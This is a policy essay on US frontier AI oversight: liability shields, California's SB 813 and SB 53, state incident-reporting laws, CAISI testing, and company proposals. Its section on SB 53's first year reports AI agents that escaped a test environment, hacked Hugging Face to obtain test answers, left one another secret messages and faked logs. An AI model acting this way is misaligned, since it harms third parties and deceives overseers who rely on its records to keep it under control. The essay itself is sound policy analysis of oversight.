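Ball justifies the immunity by comparing AI with the telephone and electricity, and he thinks it will become just as basic to the economy. If a criminal defrauds thousands of people by phone, the victims can't sue the phone company. An electricity company may have to pay if a badly maintained power line starts a fire, but not if a customer misuses the current. American courts also tend to ask whether a company could reasonably have foreseen a harm. Since people use intelligence for everything they do, it is hard to name a misuse of an intelligent machine that its maker could not have foreseen.

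He also doubts that courts would produce good safety rules. Judges and juries without specialist knowledge would write the first standards, in whatever order accidents occurred. Lawyers would sue the richest company involved, which might not be the most at fault. Only about half of what defendants pay in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme that compensates people injured by vaccines.

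Ball weakens the comparison with the telephone when he notes that the industries with this kind of protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, whereas AI developers would get theirs by joining a voluntary scheme. Developers can also do more about misuse than a phone company can. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, and if they host a model themselves, they can watch for suspicious use. Ball lists both tasks among the work that governance should encourage.

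The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of a bill that would have put a similar scheme into law, sets out the case against the exchange. The possibility of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to be careful and lets injured people recover their losses. Immunity weakens that incentive and prevents injured people from recovering their losses, so they bear the cost of harm for which they were not responsible.

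Ball's proposal partly answers the point about care. A private body would check every year, rather than only after an accident, that the developer met a higher standard than the law usually demands, and a grossly negligent developer would still have to pay damages. Ball is also willing to weaken the immunity. It could exclude harms above a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage, or it could become a presumption that the developer had been careful, which a victim could try to disprove.

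His answer on compensation is much weaker. If criminals used a certified model to break into a hospital's computers, and the developer had been careless but not grossly negligent, the hospital would have to pay for the damage under Ball's preferred version unless it could recover the money from the criminals. Ball praises the vaccine scheme for delivering more money to victims, but his outline doesn't include a similar fund for people harmed by AI. Adding one would meet much of the objection, although someone would have to decide how much developers should pay into it.

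### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 brought the idea to the California legislature in March 2025. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, though he published his proposal in a personal capacity. Fathom wanted the state to approve private verifiers and hoped to become one, so it was promoting rules for a market in which it expected to sell. It told the Judiciary Committee's staff that probably only a handful of organisations had the expertise, and that it was one of them.

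The first version was more generous to developers than Ball's proposal. The Attorney General would designate "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be a defence against any claim except intentional misconduct. The defence would cover recklessness and gross negligence, and it would apply even when nobody else had misused the model.

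Supervision was also weak. The Attorney General had to consider whether an applicant was independent of the AI industry, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee found no threshold for independence. Each certifier would audit its own independence once a year, and the Attorney General couldn't change a certifier's plan. The California Chamber of Commerce and the state's association of consumer lawyers both opposed the bill. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed it as a way to manage risk without heavy-handed regulation, but warned lawmakers to be careful about who did the certifying.

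By May, certification no longer gave developers a complete defence. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a "rebuttable presumption" that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could overcome with evidence to the contrary. The official summaries of each version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), indicate that the legislature removed this presumption in January 2026 and did not restore it. The January rewrite centred the bill on a new state commission and renamed the certifiers independent verification organizations, or IVOs.

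| Version of SB 813 | Who would approve the private bodies | What their work would do for a developer in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Defeat any claim for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | Create a presumption of reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut |
| January 2026 | A new state AI commission | No protection in the official summary |
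| Signed September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Count as relevant evidence, without deciding the case |

The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains neither immunity nor a presumption. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The developer's lawyers could therefore cite the audit as evidence of care, and the hospital's could argue that it was superficial. SB 813 does not make a company liable merely for failing to meet one of these standards, but it leaves liability under other laws in place.

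The legislature also dropped an ambitious plan for two sets of standards. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an intermediate version of the bill would have had the commission write a minimum set for compliance with California law and an advanced set for systems that went well beyond it. The signed law has no commission and does not require anyone to write either set.

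Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a related bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. In an official statement quoted in MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026), he said that AI demands "sustained action from every level of government". Two years earlier he had vetoed a broader frontier AI bill, objecting that it would apply strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting.

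### What California must do by January 2028

California's Government Operations Agency will decide which auditors become IVOs. By 1 January 2028 it must publish the application requirements and the criteria for designation, and set procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. The law gives no date for designating the IVOs themselves, so California could meet this deadline without having designated any. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) instead describes it as the deadline for certifying the organisations.

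An applicant has to submit its qualifications and the tests and methods it intends to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An IVO may take payment from those companies at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an IVO could still have an incentive to please a company that might hire it again. When the agency decides whether to remove an IVO, the grounds it must consider include misleading statements in an audit report, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

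The agency must also convene working groups to help it identify standards and write the criteria, and must report the groups' findings to the legislature. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Ball warns that rival developers who share safety research directly risk breaking antitrust law, and such a forum might ease that problem. Consumer, labour and civil society groups are on a separate list of people whom the agency consults "as appropriate", and the law doesn't guarantee them a place in the working groups. The working groups only advise the agency, which makes the decisions. Even if public interest groups are consulted, they get much less than the seat in negotiations that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for them.

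Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and on any change in its governance or funding that affects its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains why. An earlier version of the bill would have required IVOs to report on whether existing tests and safeguards were adequate for the risks of AI. The signed law does not require this, so the legislature will not necessarily learn what IVOs have found.

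### The auditor registry and a study in Virginia

AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the same agency must set up a registry by 1 January 2029, and that from then on auditors must register before carrying out a "covered AI audit". Such an audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. CIO Dive adds that the registry comes with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

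The two laws therefore cover different kinds of work. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write and implement a safety framework, so a firm that audited the controls a developer uses to do this would probably have to register. A firm is designated as an IVO for its expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system, which is closer to the knowledge needed for an adequacy assessment, and an IVO doesn't have to offer audits of legal compliance.

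OpenAI supported both bills and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still taking shape, which could leave companies with conflicting rules. SB 813 partly addresses this complaint by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to accept audits that companies have already commissioned for similar purposes. Virginia's HB 797 provides for a study.

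### What remains voluntary

SB 813 expressly does not require any company to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit before developing, releasing or operating an AI system in California. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer can ignore it, or hire an outside evaluator that has no designation, as developers already do.

That is very different from a regulatory market. The state sets no level of safety for private regulators to achieve, and an IVO cannot set requirements for a developer or fine it. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of revocation to keep private regulators honest, but that threat has little force here. If the agency revoked an IVO's designation, the IVO would lose its official status and perhaps some business, but its clients could keep releasing models.

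California also removed the protection from lawsuits that was meant to make a voluntary scheme work. Without it, a developer's main reasons to hire an IVO are that a good audit might help in court and might reassure customers. Ball thinks the effect on reputation could matter more than an ordinary government fine to companies that sell to banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses. But Ball had in mind something close to an official certificate, and SB 813 includes a disclaimer that it is not a state recommendation or endorsement of any AI system.

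The law could still become the first stage of a real market, because finding competent verifiers and agreeing on how to judge them may be the slowest part of building one. A later statute could then require frontier developers to hire an IVO, and insurers or large customers could require it sooner. Until someone does, demand for IVOs will come from the developers themselves, who can decide whether to commission an assessment and, within the limits of any contract, what it covers.

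## The case for company-written safety rules enforced by law

A year before its verifier laws, California passed SB 53, which requires each large developer to write and publish its own safety framework, follow it, and report certain failures to the state. Supporters think developers should write the rules because they know their systems best. The law is meant to stop a company from dropping a promise once keeping it becomes expensive.

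The idea is much older than frontier AI. Ayres and Braithwaite, who proposed tripartism, also described enforced self-regulation. The regulator tells each company to write rules for its own circumstances, then approves the draft or sends it back if the rules are too weak. The company's compliance staff do most of the daily checking, government inspectors check that they do it properly, and the state can punish the company for breaking its own rules. Such rules can fit a company more closely than a general regulation and change more quickly, and managers may be more willing to follow rules they wrote themselves. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a similar point about AI, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The danger of enforced self-regulation is that a company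 will write rules that are easy to keep, which is why the regulator has to approve them.

### Whether voluntary rules would be enough

Some developers have wanted even less regulation than this. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. It warned Governor Newsom that large firms could absorb the cost of compliance but young companies often could not (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). That argument is weak against SB 53, which reserves its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

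There is a better case for voluntary rules. The leading developers were publishing safety frameworks before any state required them to, as the legislature acknowledged in the opening findings of SB 53. A voluntary framework may also be more ambitious. If breaking a promise can lead to a fine, a company's lawyers will want it to promise less, and its researchers may hesitate to write down a goal they could miss.

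In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature said that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. A company under pressure from rivals can also abandon a voluntary rule without breaking any law.

OpenAI has since changed its position. In August 2026, after its models had hacked another company, it asked California to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to require stronger cybersecurity. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could give established developers a "moat" against newer competitors, but might still be necessary.

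### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 was a compromise. State Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. After Newsom vetoed it in 2024, he convened a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, originally required independent audits from 2030. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the legislature dropped the audits to address opponents' concerns, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 without an independent audit requirement, so it relies much more on trust than on verification.

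The law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning. All of them must publish basic information when they release a model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the large companies must have a safety framework, and only they can face the law's civil penalties.

The framework deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control. Harm that builds up through thousands of small frauds does not count. The developer must describe how it:

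- sets and tests thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and chooses safeguards in response
- reviews the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- uses outside assessors
- protects the weights of unreleased models
- manages the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around the company's oversight
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents

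The developer must also explain how it draws on existing standards, makes sure staff follow the framework, and decides when to update it. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and keep the unredacted version for five years.

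SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

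The developer has 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office has to review only the developers' reports. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, as are the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers send to the office. From January 2027, the office must report annually on incidents to the governor and legislature, without naming the companies.

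The law also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop these employees from warning the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, or punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. An engineer in another department who noticed a false statement in a safety report would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this narrow coverage to late amendments.

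A large developer that violates its own framework, misses a required report or makes a misleading statement about its compliance faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that qualifies as large, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the association of hospitals that would have had a right to enforce under tripartism could only pass on its evidence.

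### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern, but give developers less time to report incidents and allow larger fines for repeat offenders. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also notes that both states require large developers to file information about their ownership and business, and that New York lets officials make further rules.

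| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

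Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it goes significantly further than the other two laws because it requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* also lists provisions on access, which any compliance audit depends on, and on keeping records and publishing the results. Officials can use the records to investigate an audit that later looks doubtful, and outsiders can see from the published results when a company has failed.

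Illinois doesn't license the auditors, however, so a developer has more freedom in choosing one than it would under a regulatory market. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that enforcement will also stay with the state, through its attorney general and emergency management agency, and that private parties cannot sue.

The three state laws may have effects well beyond those states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, since developers will offer the same models in these states as elsewhere. They can serve as one only if Congress does not displace them.

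### The first year of SB 53

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the attack had come from agents running on two of its models, one of them unreleased. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

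This was close to what SB 53's drafters had feared, yet the law probably didn't require OpenAI to report it. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, and nobody was hurt. The fourth requires deception that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought it uncertain whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had just used every available means to solve the task, and they thought the higher risk would be even harder to show. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

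Later findings strengthened the case that the agents had been deceptive. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported in late August that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Whether the condition about catastrophic risk was met would still be in dispute. New York and Illinois use the same definition of an incident, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped.

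OpenAI told the public more than the law seems to have required, as supporters of voluntary rules can fairly point out. But it also decided what outsiders could examine. It confined METR and Redwood to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. The state's attorney general has opened an investigation, which may answer some of the questions OpenAI kept out of the researchers' report.

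There is even less evidence on whether developers follow their frameworks. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The state's first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027.

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study meant as a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. It doesn't measure whether the law has made models safer. Singer and colleagues argue that regulators face an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 offers a way out by making developers produce evidence on which lawmakers can base later rules.

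The study finds that the need for such evidence has grown. Risks that were hypothetical have become documented, as models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and Singer and colleagues expect more incidents of this kind, with worse consequences. They regard SB 53 as a critical first step but not the last one. They recommend that California:

- build up the supply of people and organisations able to evaluate models
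- make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents
- prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities grow very quickly

They also identify decisions that will shape how the law works for years, including which companies it should cover and how much detail a framework should contain.

The Hugging Face case is a problem for their argument, because a law meant to produce evidence apparently didn't require a report of one of the year's most revealing incidents. But the case also supports their recommendation on incident reporting, and Arnold and Llerena suggest how to carry it out. Developers would report stolen weights and losses of control even if nobody had been hurt, along with anything unexpected that reveals a dangerous capability or a security failure. Officials would have the power to investigate, since the present form requires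 little more than a date and a short description. Developers could report less urgent incidents on a slower schedule to limit the burden.

Several contributors to the Carnegie study have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One of its writers now works for California's Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, and Ball, who was on its advisory group, has joined OpenAI. These moves are unsurprising in a small field, but they leave fewer people who can judge the law from outside.

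### How a vague framework passes and a demanding one fails

Better incident reports would not fix the main weakness of company-written rules, which is that enforcing them can penalise a company for promising more. Suppose Company A's framework promises to test for dangerous hacking ability "where appropriate", while Company B's promises that two outside teams will each spend 40 hours attacking every model before staff may use it. The companies build equally capable models. At A, an employee runs an automated test for an afternoon and the company releases the model. At B, the first team works its full 40 hours, but a server failure limits the second to 36, and staff start using the model the next morning. B has broken its rule and A arguably has not, even though B tested its model more thoroughly.

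Outside experts spent 76 hours attacking B's model and none attacking A's, yet an auditor who checks only compliance would have to pass A and fail B. A considered an afternoon of testing appropriate, and nothing in its framework would let the auditor disagree. B broke a clear rule, for which California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

The easiest remedy for B is to weaken its rule. SB 53 permits this as long as B publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, and B's lawyers might well recommend A's wording. Yearly audits in Illinois could add to the pressure to weaken the rule, because an auditor is likely to notice B's four missing hours and will find nothing to report at A. Weak reporting rules can have a similar effect. Arnold and Llerena warn that if the law requires a company to report only the risk assessments it carries out, and sets no minimum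 for them, the company has a reason to carry out fewer or less rigorous ones.

In California, a large developer that left out a required subject could face a penalty for failing to publish a compliant framework. But the law only requires the company to describe its approach to each subject and doesn't say how strict that approach must be. Under enforced self-regulation, the regulator would have sent A's draft back. No California official has to approve a framework before it takes effect, and an official given that job would need enough expertise to recognise a weak one.

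A dispute in February 2026 suggests how ambiguity might help a developer. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) reports a remark by Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, that OpenAI appeared to be calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it hadn't followed its plan when it released a model. This is one critic's interpretation, not a finding that OpenAI broke the law.

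Defenders of SB 53 can reply that A has to publish its framework too, so customers, journalists and legislators can compare it with B's and see that A has promised almost nothing. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, makes such comparisons in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers with the help of an independent review panel.

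Publication also let critics judge OpenAI by its own rules after the Hugging Face hack. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that on a plain reading of OpenAI's framework, the models had reached its highest danger level, "critical". OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions on this. In August, the company announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. Outsiders can't tell whether the criticism influenced that decision.

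The reply is therefore partly right. Published frameworks help outsiders question a company, especially when they are specific, as OpenAI's was on this point. A phrase like "where appropriate" gives critics very little to argue with. Comparing documents also can't show whether B kept its promises, and A may lose little from a poor comparison if its customers care more about price and performance.

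An auditor could judge adequacy as well as compliance. A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier to judge both every six months. The verifier would need a standard for deciding whether an afternoon is too short, and A's framework doesn't contain one.

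## The case for government standards and government testing

Some reformers want a public body to write that standard and test the models itself. Developers would hand over models and records, and auditors, researchers and contractors would supply evidence and labour, but none of them would decide how safe a model must be.

In a letter to the US Senate dated 16 September 2026, twenty organisations argued for government standards. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026), whose signatories range from Consumer Reports and Common Cause to the Institute for Family Studies and several AI safety groups. They point to that summer's incidents, in which AI models escaped human oversight and broke into other people's computers, and to whistleblowers' accounts. They argue that companies can choose what to disclose under voluntary transparency and have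 not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. As a result, they say, neither lawmakers nor the public can tell what these models can do or whether companies keep their own commitments. They therefore want the government, not AI companies, to set mandatory safety standards. They also want compulsory independent audits and a federal law that lets states add stricter rules.

This is a good case against letting developers set their own standards. It doesn't settle who should do the testing, because private auditors could also carry out the independent evaluations that the signatories want. The companies' failures also don't show that officials would do better. Supporters of government testing still need to show what a government can do that others can't.

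### Mandate, secret knowledge and compulsion

This view also draws support from Hadfield and Clark, who argue that a government answerable to voters should decide how much risk to accept. A chemist can estimate how much a model would help a poisoner, but her expertise doesn't entitle her to decide for everyone else how much help is tolerable. OpenAI accepts this principle in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for a federal law, which would leave decisions about the pace of AI to democratic processes rather than to any one lab. But the principle only concerns who sets the standard, and Hadfield and Clark would leave the testing to licensed private firms.

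A better reason for the government to run the tests too is that some of the knowledge needed to judge the results is secret. Suppose a model gives correct instructions for one step in making a nerve agent. Any good chemist can confirm that they are correct, but their importance depends on whether this is the step that usually defeats amateurs, and the people who know that may work in weapons programmes or intelligence agencies and be unable to discuss it. Similarly, an intelligence agency may know which software flaws hostile states are already using in cyberattacks. A developer or private auditor without access to such secrets could misjudge how dangerous a model is.

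The advantage has limits. Officials can share secrets with a few private testers who hold security clearances, and they don't always share them with one another. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that borrows the blueprint's title, Khan (2026) points out that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use such intelligence in model tests do not yet exist in usable form. Intelligence is also unlikely to reveal much about whether a model will deceive its developer or speed up AI research. Developers and outside researchers probably know more about those risks than any government does.

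Governments can also legally require a company to hand over an unreleased model, keep records and answer questions, and can punish it for refusing. This power matters most when a company uses a model internally or doesn't want outside scrutiny. But a legislature can give private auditors the same power, as Illinois has done, so the state doesn't have to do the testing itself.

### What the public testers do now

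Neither of the best-known public testing bodies can compel developers to act. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described its task at the time by saying that people would want to know whether someone had checked a model, but "we're not going to regulate it".

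CAISI works through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which let it test models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model would do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from across government can take part. CAISI reports its findings to the developer, which decides what to change.

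The British government created its institute in 2023 without a statute, so it too depends on developers' agreement. Its staff test whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and how well safeguards resist attack. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

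CAISI has also had a turbulent year. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been standing in. CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politicians alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others hope it will bring the centre more attention and money. By late October the administration had renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still publishes guidance. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help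 a person gets from a model.

The Associated Press compares this with car safety. US government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the results and prescribe national standards, so manufacturers know what they must achieve and buyers can compare cars. CAISI tests AI models only when a company agrees, and it doesn't prescribe standards or publish the results. That weakens the argument from democratic mandate, because voters can't hold a government responsible for test results they never see.

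### How a private firm can supply the labour

A chemistry test called DualChem shows how a government might use private labour without giving up its authority. Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests for government and business, developed it with CAISI under a joint research agreement dating from February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts selected 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. All the questions are "dual-use", meaning the answers could be used for good or harm.

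Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best managed about 67%. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered. The researchers had expected models to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Scale has kept the questions private because a model trained on a published test can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

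Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. A DualChem score of 67% doesn't establish how much a model would help a poisoner, or how often it should refuse, and until someone answers those questions the test isn't a safety standard. The firm that writes the test still has some influence over the policy decisions, because it helps determine which abilities officials notice. Scale also has a commercial interest in government testing, and Fenkell offered to build similar tests for any other subject officials care about.

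### The June 2026 order

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the security agencies a larger part in testing. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to set up a voluntary scheme within 60 days. The scheme works as follows:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how good a model is at hacking. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
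2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The length of access was disputed. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

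The order creates no duty for developers to take part, and one clause states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. The order also covers only hacking, so it would exclude a model that could help to design a pathogen but was poor at hacking. It doesn't mention CAISI, although the agencies in charge must consult NIST. Putting the NSA in charge of the threshold makes sense if secret knowledge is the main reason for government testing, but it moves the work further from public view.

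The White House announced in August that the framework was ready, but would not reveal what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The Next Web reported that the tests and the threshold are classified but the framework itself is not. The administration had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There are sound reasons to hide the test questions, as Scale did, but it is much harder to see why the public shouldn't know what companies have agreed to do.

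### Two company proposals

OpenAI published its blueprint on the day Trump signed the order, and Anthropic followed eight days later. Both companies want Congress to go beyond voluntary testing, but they would give the government different powers.

OpenAI proposes making CAISI a permanent institution with more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

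A private outside auditor would also check every year whether each large developer was following its safety framework and other requirements. Private organisations certified by CAISI would make periodic technical assessments of security, internal use and progress towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. These assessments could identify risks that a test before public release would miss.

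Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would start with private evaluators, which a government body might later supplement or replace. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each company would test its models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. It would also publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would then see the unredacted report, examine the company's most capable models, question the company, and publish a review stating whether it agreed with the company's view of the risk.

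Anthropic also wants the government to have a way to block or deter dangerous releases. Amodei compares this to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration, and wants the release of a model blocked or reversed if it fails to meet high safety standards. The framework is more tentative, and offers the power as one of several "possible approaches". An agency could act on any of four violations:

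- The developer has not completed and published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic suggests that, to prevent abuse, the agency might have to go to court for these remedies and might not be allowed to act on its own view of the risk.

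| | June 2026 order | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | CAISI, before public release of the most capable models | The developer, with regular reviews by at least one independent evaluator |
| Who decides on release | Developer | Developer, which must publish CAISI's findings and its response | Developer, unless the government uses a power to block or restrict |
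| What happens on delay | Government access lasts 30 days at most, and the order doesn't hold the model back afterwards | If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may release without penalty | A missing or rushed evaluation is a violation that could lead to a fine or a ban on further releases |
| Role of private assessors | None in the order | Yearly compliance audits and periodic technical assessments | Main outside evaluators, until government can supplement or replace them |

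OpenAI would therefore have the government test models without making the final decision, while Anthropic might let it decide but leave the testing to others. Each proposal meets only part of the case for government control. If Congress adopted Anthropic's limit on the agency's discretion, officials who believed a model was dangerous could act on that danger only if the developer or the evaluator had reported it, or if there had been some other violation. Anthropic's framework also requires evaluations at regular intervals rather than before each release, so it is less like aircraft certification than Amodei's comparison suggests.

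The proposals differ most when a tester is short of time. Suppose the law gives CAISI 30 days, its staff can examine two models at once, and four developers submit models in the same week. Under OpenAI's plan, two of the models could go on sale on day 31 without a finished evaluation. Under Anthropic's, a developer would be in violation if its evaluator ran out of time, so it would have a reason to start the evaluation early. Anthropic doesn't explain what should happen if the evaluator is a government body and the government causes the delay.

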